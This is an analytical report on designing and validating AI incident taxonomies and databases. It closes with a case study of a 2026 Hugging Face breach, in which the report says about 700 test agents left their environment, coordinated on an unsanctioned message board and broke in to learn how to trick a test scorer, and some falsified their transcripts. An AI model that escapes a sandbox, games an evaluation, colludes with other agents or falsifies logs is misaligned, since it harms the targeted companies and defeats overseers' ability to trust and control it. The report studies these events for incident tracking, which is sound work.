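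Agreement is difficult partly because each incident gets only one main failure. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The incident is labelled a reliability failure, and the lack of a human check before the police response is noted as a contributing factor. A coder who agreed on every fact but thought the missing check mattered more would choose another label.

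The coders also had trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use. Li and colleagues' catalogue of generative AI incidents has entries with the same names, and "malicious use" was its most common failure, so a similar disagreement could affect their totals.

The best evidence on coder agreement for the 24 subdomains of the MIT domain taxonomy comes from company documents rather than incidents. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the risks that two coders found in the same passage by dividing the number both chose by the number at least one chose. This score averaged 0.48 to 0.64 between pairs of people, meaning that both people found roughly half of the risks that either found. Between a language model and a person, it averaged 0.51 to 0.76.

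Mengesha and colleagues also compared people's judgments with a model's on two of their monitoring questions. Three people checked whether incidents matched a question about injuries and damage from autonomous vehicles, and four did the same for a question about chatbots. The table shows the average kappa.

| Decision | Vehicles: two people | Vehicles: model and person | Chatbots: two people | Chatbots: model and person |
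|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject? | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right risk event? | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Full match? | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. It did much worse on whether a vehicle incident involved the right kind of event. This may be partly because it was instructed to answer "indeterminate" instead of "false" when in doubt. "Indeterminate" and "false" count as different answers in the second row but not in the third, where neither is a full match.

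Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a "sanity check" and say that it has negligible statistical power. They tested one model once. They suspect that the model's kappa of 1.0 with one person on the chatbot question arose because that person had seen the model's labels. For a proper test, they recommend at least five people per question, a second model and a second run.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

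Human coding is slow, so large projects increasingly leave it to language models. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does this for the AI Incident Database. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have both used the tracker's results.

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes a tool he built that uses a model to summarise the reports on an incident, identify the harms, and assign labels from the MIT domain and causal taxonomies. The model rates the severity of each harm in a separate step. For that step it is given only a structured account of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The ratings cover ten types of harm and use the scale in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The tool also assigns a risk level under the EU AI Act, and stores a short justification for every decision so that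 people can trace errors.

Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some ratings were further off, in certain cases because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the instructions the models receive. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each label. The researchers compared eight models' answers with the reviewers' agreed answers.

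For severity and legal risk level, whose categories are ordered, they used a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Before their discussion, the two reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale, and 0.56 on legal risk level.

Several models did at least as well as this human baseline on severity, domain and the causal characteristics. On the 24 subdomains, the models that fell short did so by about one incident. The models did worst on legal risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy.

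This baseline is easier to meet than it seems, because it measures how well the two reviewers agreed with each other, while the models' scores measure agreement with the reviewers' joint answer. Suppose the reviewers agreed on seven incidents out of ten, and each reviewer's answer was chosen for half of the rest. Each reviewer would then match the joint answer 85% of the time, so a model that matched it 70% of the time would meet the baseline but do worse than either reviewer.

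The sample also has only ten incidents, each with one subdomain, so at least 14 of the 24 subdomains are untested. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one that sets aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking later versions.

The pilot also measured how often a model gives the same label when it classifies the same incident three times. The average was 94% for Opus 4.6 and 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) deals with inconsistency by having a model classify each incident three times and keeping the categories that appear at least twice. This works well against random errors. If a model wrongly adds a category in 20% of runs, it will do so in two or more of three runs only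 about 10% of the time. Repeating the classification doesn't help if the model misreads a definition, because the model will probably repeat the mistake in every run.

Larger tests are feasible. For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), three people coded a sample of 200 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository by how organisations had tried to make amends and who was involved. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 87% of the actions and 79% of the people and organisations correctly, and the researchers then used it to label the remaining incidents.

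### Three models and 6,639 incidents

The largest test concerns security risks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, based mainly on expert opinion. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the experts' ranking with actual incidents. Both help lead the top-ten project, and they present the study as exploratory.

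The study covered 6,639 incidents, 6,297 from software vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models each assigned every incident to one of 20 entries or marked it "out of scope". The entries were the ten risks on the existing list, six candidates, and four narrower risks that OWASP had merged into broader ones.

Human checks showed that the labels varied widely in precision, the share of incidents under a label that belong there. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a system's instructions, but 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many systems use to search documents. An average over all 20 entries would have hidden this difference, so designers should report agreement for each category as well as for the whole scheme.

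The errors and disagreements clustered where entries were close in meaning:

- The models confused weaknesses in embeddings with poisoned training data.
- They struggled to separate revealing a system's hidden instructions from overriding them, and many attackers do the first in order to do the second.
- Misinformation, weaponised use of AI, and attacks through images, video or audio also overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is all three.

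If analysts know how often a label is wrong, they can correct the totals:

true number ≈ number labelled × precision ÷ share of true cases found

For example, if the models put 100 incidents under an entry with 13% precision and find half of the true cases, the corrected total is 100 × 0.13 ÷ 0.5 = 26. The correction doesn't show which 13 of the 100 incidents are real, so it doesn't much help an engineer looking for examples. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate statistical version that also carries the uncertainty through to the final ranking, but all 323 of their dedicated precision checks were on security incidents, so they had no measured precision for the AIAAIC cases.

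The answer key is also open to question. A single reviewer, who was also the project's author, labelled 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' labels and again afterwards. The reviewer's first labels differed from the models' consensus in about 900 cases (75%), but the final ones differed in only 553. The reviewer therefore switched to the consensus label in roughly 350 cases or more. Seeing the models' labels may have helped the reviewer notice something they had missed, or it may have swayed them without good reason. A second reviewer who never saw the models' labels could help settle this.

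The experts' rankings were very different from those based on the incident data. The weighted kappa between them was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came 12th in the incident data. They ranked misinformation 13th, but it came second in the data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies now defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. They also suggest that AIAAIC's many deepfake cases inflate misinformation's ranking. Experts also gave high ranks to some new threats with hardly any recorded incidents.

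Lambros and Wilson nonetheless call the experts' ranking robust. They had four models, all released in 2024 or 2025, relabel the evaluation set, and none did better than the original classifier. The original classifier's risk ranking also correlated strongly (0.918) with the ranking from the reviewer's labels. This suggests that the incident-based ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of model. These results don't support the experts' ranking, which didn't use a classifier and still differs from the incident-based one. The blended list is also a weak test of the experts' ranking, because their votes have three quarters of the weight.

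### Whether the categories fit the incidents

Several further tests can show problems that agreement figures miss. One is to measure the residual category. Lambros and Wilson report that 2,394 of their incidents, or 36%, ended up out of scope. These include wrongful matches by facial recognition and discriminatory hiring tools, which a list of language-model vulnerabilities was never meant to cover. The large residual therefore reflects how they collected incidents more than gaps in the list. (They also say that their base classifier never chose "out of scope", and don't explain how this fits with the 36%.)

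A small number of unclassified incidents can also mislead, because coders who must choose a category will classify every incident, even when the categories fit badly. Designers also need to separate incidents that fit no category from those with too little information to classify. Jiao and colleagues could not assign an individual harm in 112 of their 1,331 cases (8.4%) because of gaps in the reporting, which new categories would not have fixed.

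To test for overlap, coders can mark every category that applies to an incident and count how often each pair appears together. If two categories nearly always appear together, the designer can probably merge them. Wang and colleagues' catalogue of agent failures averages 1.6 labels per incident, so overlap is common there. The MIT pilot made models choose a single category from each taxonomy, which hides overlap. MIT suggests having them score the relevance of every category instead.

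A stricter test is to fix the definitions and apply them to incidents the designers have not seen, ideally ones recorded later. Few AI schemes have been tested this way. Bajaj built a keyword classifier that assigns 49 of 50 incidents to the intended class, but wrote its rules using the same incidents and so claims only that it is consistent. Lambros and Wilson tried their method on 46 AI-agent incidents that another OWASP group had selected independently, and reproduced only 26% of the labels. Li and colleagues similarly had to add "malicious use" to an older list.

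The most demanding test is whether a category predicts which incidents will recur or how severe they will be. None of these studies includes that test. As with suspected features, an analyst who finds an unusually high share of severe cases in a category has to check the pattern on later incidents. The table uses invented figures to show two possible results for a category with 100 incidents in each period.

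| | Severe cases, earlier period | Later period, if the pattern is real | Later period, if it was chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the category (100 incidents) | 30 | 28 | 11 |
| All other incidents (300) | 10 | 12 | 29 |

Categories used to predict an outcome must not include that outcome in their definitions. A category called "loss of life", for example, will predict severity perfectly, but only because it already describes severity. The analyst also needs a reliable measure of the outcome. If two reviewers reach a kappa of only 0.31 on severity, errors in their ratings could hide a real pattern, so deaths or financial losses would be safer measures where reports give them.

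### The AI Incident Database's criteria

Anyone who wants to add a taxonomy to the AI Incident Database has to satisfy criteria that ask for some of this evidence. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles:

1. **Relevance:** the taxonomy covers AI failures, hazards or incidents in the database and doesn't largely duplicate an existing one.
2. **Rigour:** it draws on research or substantial industry experience, and its designers document how they chose and defined the categories. The policy strongly prefers peer review or academic validation.
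3. **Practicality:** coders can clearly apply the categories to the database's incidents, and the definitions can resolve disputes.
4. **Neutrality:** the categories don't blame anyone involved or promote a product.
5. **Maintenance:** preferably, the organisation behind it will keep clarifying it and classifying new incidents, and has already applied it to the existing ones.
6. **Licensing:** the database can publish the classifications under its open licence.
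7. **Interoperability:** software can read the taxonomy, and each category has a unique identifier.

Neutrality could exclude some of the existing schemes. Scott and Yampolskiy's value "negligent", for example, is hard to apply without blaming someone.

Under practicality, the AI Incident Database also requires a taxonomy to have enough categories for people to learn from it, but not so many that it is hard to use. It gives no figure, sets no minimum for agreement between coders, and includes no test of whether categories predict anything. The right number depends on the incidents and on what people want to learn from them, but the tests above could make the requirement more concrete. A scheme has too many categories if trained coders can't reliably tell neighbouring ones apart in the available reports, and too few if incidents in the same category keep differing in severity, recurrence or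 remedy in ways that coders could have recorded.

A scheme can be too fine in some places and too broad in others. The OWASP list draws a finer distinction between embedding weaknesses and data poisoning than the models could apply, while its misinformation entry covers everything from deepfakes to false chatbot answers. Its designers would have to merge or redefine some entries and split others, which might leave the number of entries unchanged.

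## Combining fixed fields with an open record, and revising both

Designers who want to split a category have to reclassify the incidents already in it. They can do so only if the records hold more than the old label, which is the main argument for a layered record. It has four parts:

1. a few compulsory fields, which everyone who reports an incident has to fill in;
2. a longer set of optional fields;
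3. a narrative in plain words, kept with the evidence for it, such as logs, articles or court rulings;
4. classifications under one or more taxonomies, which coders add afterwards and can replace.

The compulsory fields let analysts count every incident in the same way, and the narrative holds any details the fields don't cover. Coders can redo the classifications without changing the narrative, because the two are separate.

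### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's version of such a form. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own monitor, an OECD framework for describing AI systems and a portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that they considered essential. Seven of the resulting 29 are compulsory:

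- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Since the description and supporting material are on this list, even the shortest valid report has a narrative and some evidence. But the date, the country, the system's name and the company behind it are optional. The framework lets adopters make more fields compulsory, and the date would be an obvious choice because analysts can't place an undated report in a yearly count.

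The selection cut technical criteria most heavily. It kept six of the 30 candidate criteria about a system's data, model and task, compared with nine of the 14 about basic facts such as title and date. This suits a form that members of the public can fill in, but most of the underlying cause has to be explained in the narrative.

Some of the fixed values are also coarse. The field for how the system relates to the incident has the value "overreliance and intentional misuse", which combines two very different things. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who gave 830,000 euros to scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt. The scammers' misuse gets the same value as the overreliance of a lawyer who trusts a chatbot's invented citation. Only the description or an optional field would distinguish the two.

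A form can have compulsory fields even when filing a report is voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats enforcement as a separate design choice, alongside the type of incident and the anonymity of the person reporting it. Either a voluntary or a legally required reporting system could use the OECD's seven fields.

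### Several taxonomies for the same record

The AI Incident Database provides the fourth layer by hosting rival taxonomies. The three in its *List of taxonomies* are CSET's harm taxonomy, GMF and the MIT taxonomies. Contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies, so the database's editors don't have to settle every disagreement. For example, a dispute over whether the cause in the Air Canada case was "AI" or "human" affects only one MIT label in the record.

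The drawback is that the database depends on its contributors to keep the labels current. It still applies the older MIT list, which lacks one subdomain found in the current version. A search for that subdomain would therefore find nothing, even if the database holds incidents that belong there.

### A registry for AI agents

Neither the OECD's compulsory fields nor the AI Incident Database's basic record covers what matters most about AI agents, such as which tools an agent could use and whether a person had to approve its actions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) requires fields for details like these in every record.

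The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a permanent number, a link to a source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The researchers could not retrieve a source for another 52 leads, so they kept these separate and left them out of all statistics. If a source doesn't give a field's value, the coder enters "unknown".

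The registry has one field for whether anyone suffered real harm and another for how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm, but Kumar and colleagues warn that this figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. If they had found twice as many demonstrations, and the same share of those demonstrations had involved harm, the overall figure would have fallen to 33% without any agent becoming safer.

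The fields are more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every test case involves an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records involve none. A developer who used only InjecAgent would not find out whether an agent might delete a database unprompted.

A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the registry has no measure of agreement between independent coders. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they code it.

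### Burden, blanks and rival counts

The most obvious objection to a layered record is the work it requires. By the OECD's count, CSET's taxonomy has 70 criteria and GMF has 18. Coding an incident fully under both of these and MIT's four fields would take 92 answers, or about 169,000 for the 1,836 incident numbers in the AI Incident Database. Sidhu and colleagues add that wider compulsory reporting burdens the authorities who receive the reports, especially if people have to review each one by hand.

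Layers reduce this burden by allowing most reports to stop early. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes a similar approach for incidents inside AI companies. It wants companies to log all cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This focuses effort where it is likely to be most useful, provided that someone can recognise a serious case before investigating it.

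Blank fields are harder to deal with. Optional fields will often be empty, and the registry's experience suggests that requiring them doesn't help much. The agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 (80%) coders couldn't tell from the sources whether the safeguards worked. Kumar and colleagues sensibly leave such fields out of their analysis. But a coder still has to search each source before entering "unknown", so a field that stays blank after hundreds of records probably belongs only on the form for full investigations.

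Layers also multiply the number of defensible totals. In the agent registry alone, the share of records with real harm can be any of these:

| Records included | Share with real harm |
|---|---|
| All records | 38% |
| Only those in which the agent itself acted | 33% |
| Only those involving generative AI | 32% |
| Generative AI, and the agent itself acted | 24% |

All four figures are correct, and anyone who wants agents to look safe or dangerous can choose among them. Comparing databases is harder still. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, checked 26 proposed fields against the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Only five were in both, among them the date and the developer. Six were in neither, including severity and cause. (The comparison covers the basic records and leaves out the taxonomies that the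 AI Incident Database hosts.)

It is better to publish each of these rival totals with its taxonomy, the taxonomy's version and the records it covers than to force everyone to use one taxonomy. A single taxonomy would remove the rival totals, but also the benefits of having several. Analysts can also show how much a result depends on doubtful labels. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it was debatable who or what had acted. Depending on how they resolved these, the 33% in the table could be anything from 27% to 42%.

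### The Hugging Face breach

An incident from July 2026 shows what the fixed fields and the open record each contribute as facts emerge. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company didn't know which model had powered the attack and was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' data.

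On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and the models had left the test environment and broken in to find solutions to the test. Later that month Hugging Face published a post-mortem, which was 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026).

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described at a conference on 5 August how the agents had worked together. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

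Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

The table shows how a coder could have filled in a record on each date.

| Field | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August |
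|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the system | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Model | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Mainly the unreleased model; GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% of activity |
| Known targets | Hugging Face | Also OpenAI's own research systems | Also accounts on four other services |
| Purpose | Unknown | To obtain test solutions | Mostly to learn how the test was scored |
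| Number of agents | Unclear | Unclear | About 700 in the attack |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human; intentional; post-deployment | AI; intent disputed; probably pre-deployment | No change |
| Agent registry: how it became public | Attack in the wild | Probably safety failure with no attacker | No change |

The compulsory OECD fields would have been easy to complete on the first day, but several other answers were wrong or missing. Most readers of the first announcement would have assumed that a criminal had used an agent to attack Hugging Face. Five days later, all three MIT values were open to revision. The timing value became unclear because OpenAI was testing the models internally, but one of them was apparently already on the market.

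Intent is disputed. The agents broke in to do better on the test, which fits MIT's definition of an intentional outcome, but OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended in its technical report, and from the company's point of view they were.

Even the apparent purpose changed. On 21 July OpenAI said that all the evidence pointed to models looking for a solution to the test. Greenblatt reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. A coder would therefore have been right to mark the July explanation as "potential" rather than "known".

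### No place for coordination

The MIT causal taxonomy, Yampolskiy's matrix and Scott and Yampolskiy's four characteristics have no place to record the agents' cooperation, so the breach would get the same codes if a single agent had done everything. This matters for prevention because a company that believes one agent misbehaved may decide to watch each agent more closely, but if hundreds cooperated, it also has to watch how they communicate.

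The OECD form has an optional checkbox for incidents linked to the interaction of several AI systems, with room for a short explanation. The agent registry has "multi-agent system" as one of 12 places where a failure can occur, and it also uses OWASP's list of ten risks for agents. One of those risks, insecure communication between agents, covers messages that someone injects, fakes, intercepts or alters. Agents that willingly help each other cheat fit it poorly, and are closer to another risk on the list, "rogue agents". Even in a scheme designed for agents, the coder would need to use the narrative to record what was unusual about this case.

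The narrative in Hugging Face's first post included a clue to the number of agents involved, describing thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had earlier believed that only one or two agents took part. A reader who returned to the post after 26 August could see that it was compatible with a much larger number.

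### What the evidence can support

Some of the saved logs were inaccurate. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (over 7%) contained output that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples the investigators saw were easy to notice, and they found no sign that agents had rewritten the original transcripts. Still, a record that includes an agent's logs should note who supplied them and whether the agent could have altered them.

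The investigators also had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they were to examine. They did not assess how well its safeguards worked, so any entry about the safeguards would rest mainly on OpenAI's own account and should be attributed to OpenAI.

Even the date of the incident is debatable. OpenAI's technical report describes unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage the agents caused in early July. The investigators' data come almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, but the web version by Wijk and colleagues gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template has separate fields for start, end and detection but doesn't define them precisely, so a coder could defend a start date in May, June or July for this incident.

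The number of incidents also depends on the rules. Under the agent registry's rules, a campaign gets one record however many victims it has. A database with one record per victim could have six, for Hugging Face, OpenAI and the four other services.

The OECD monitor could count the case more than once for a different reason. It collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD says that later articles are likely to become a separate event. OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's. Because the monitor writes its summary when it adds an entry, it could have one entry with an unknown attacker and another that names OpenAI, unless the software matched the two.

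### Whether California's law covers the breach

Breaking into another company's systems is not in itself a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Three of the law's four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The reports describe no deaths or injuries, and access to some datasets and credentials does not seem catastrophic.

That leaves a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer. Agents falsified some transcripts and tried to hide their cheating. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. But Greenblatt found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and much of the deception targeted the automatic scorer. A lawyer would have to decide whether tricking a company's scoring software counts as deceiving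 the company, and whether the conduct showed materially increased catastrophic risk. So the law might cover the case because of how the agents behaved towards OpenAI, rather than what they did to Hugging Face.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the 15 days ran from 21 July, the deadline was 5 August, three weeks before outsiders could read about the falsified transcripts. An outside coder using only the public record could not have made a good case for coding the incident as "reportable" by then.

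### When to add, split or merge

One breach doesn't justify a category for "coordinated agents". For now coordination is only suspected, so it belongs in the record as a yes/no/unknown field, not in the classification.

A large "other" category may also mean that a new category is needed. In the agent registry, 113 of the 487 records (23%) give "other" as the way the incident began. Someone would have to read those records to find out whether many describe the same unfamiliar mechanism or the sources are vague.

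Designers would normally merge two categories that coders can't tell apart. But if the two need different responses, merging them would hide a real difference, so designers should first try a clearer definition or better evidence. In the meantime, coders can use a broader category that includes both.

These changes differ greatly in how much work they create.

| Change | What to do with old records |
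|---|---|
| Merge two categories | Software can relabel all of them |
| Split a category | Reread every record in it |
| Add a category | Reread the residual category and any similar ones |
| Reword a definition | Reread at least the borderline cases |

Merging categories is easy, and a designer who keeps the old labels can undo a merger in minutes, but it is hard to undo once those labels are gone.

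### Keeping old versions

For changes to be reversible, each label needs the scheme version, the date, the name of the coder or model, and the evidence behind it. When a coder changes a label, the old one stays in the history. For the Hugging Face breach, "attack in the wild" would remain as the classification of 16 July, with the later one beside it. An analyst could then see how the incident was classified when a regulator made a decision.

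The agent registry does part of this. It never reassigns a record's number, so a new classification doesn't break references to the incident. It also records where its OWASP labels came from. Of the 451 records that the OWASP list covers, 271 have at least one label that a person assigned earlier, 175 have only labels from automatic rules, and five have a label that someone set by hand to override the rules. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the researchers know which records to check.

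Keeping the evidence matters just as much. The registry stores only short excerpts, enough to show that an event took place. Anyone recoding all 487 records for coordination between agents would have to return to the original sources, some of which may have disappeared.

### Recoding without breaking the trend

Sidhu and colleagues point out that constant revisions can make one year's figures impossible to compare with the next year's. They give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer and whose "other" class has grown large. If its owners added a "transformer" category in 2023, the figures for "other" from before and after the change might not be comparable.

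| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| "Other" in the old version | 20 | 60 | 210 |
| "Transformer", old records not recoded | 0 | 0 | 195 |
| "Transformer", old records recoded | 10 | 48 | 195 |

Without recoding, transformer incidents seem to go from zero to 195 in a single year. Recoding shows that the number was already rising more than fourfold a year. Coders can correct the earlier figures only if the records identify the system. For example, they can move an incident out of "other" if the saved article mentions ChatGPT, but not if they have only the label.

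When there are too many old records to reread, coders can use a random sample to estimate how many belong in a new category. Suppose 400 records are under "other", and coders reread a random 100 and find that 30 belong in the new category. The best estimate for all 400 is 120, with a 95% interval of about 89 to 151. At the three to five minutes per incident that Pittaras and McGregor reported for existing labels, rereading the sample takes five to eight hours, and rereading the full set takes 20 to 33. The sample is enough to correct a trend, but an engineer still won't know which of the other 300 records to read.

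Broader categories can also preserve a trend. If the taxonomy had included "neural network" as a parent category from the start, an analyst could compare its totals across all three years without recoding anything. But those totals wouldn't separate transformers from older networks.

Changing the person or system that codes incidents can disrupt a trend even if the categories stay the same. In November 2024 the OECD switched its monitor from older machine-learning techniques to language models for identifying incidents, then began relabelling earlier entries with the new method. Relabelling makes the series consistent but changes totals that people may already have cited, so the OECD would need to keep the old labels so that those figures can be checked.

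Before relabelling everything, the owner of a database can measure the effect of a new method by applying both the old and new methods to the same events. If the old method yields 100 incidents and the new one yields 130, the change of method alone would raise the recorded number of incidents by about 30% at the changeover.
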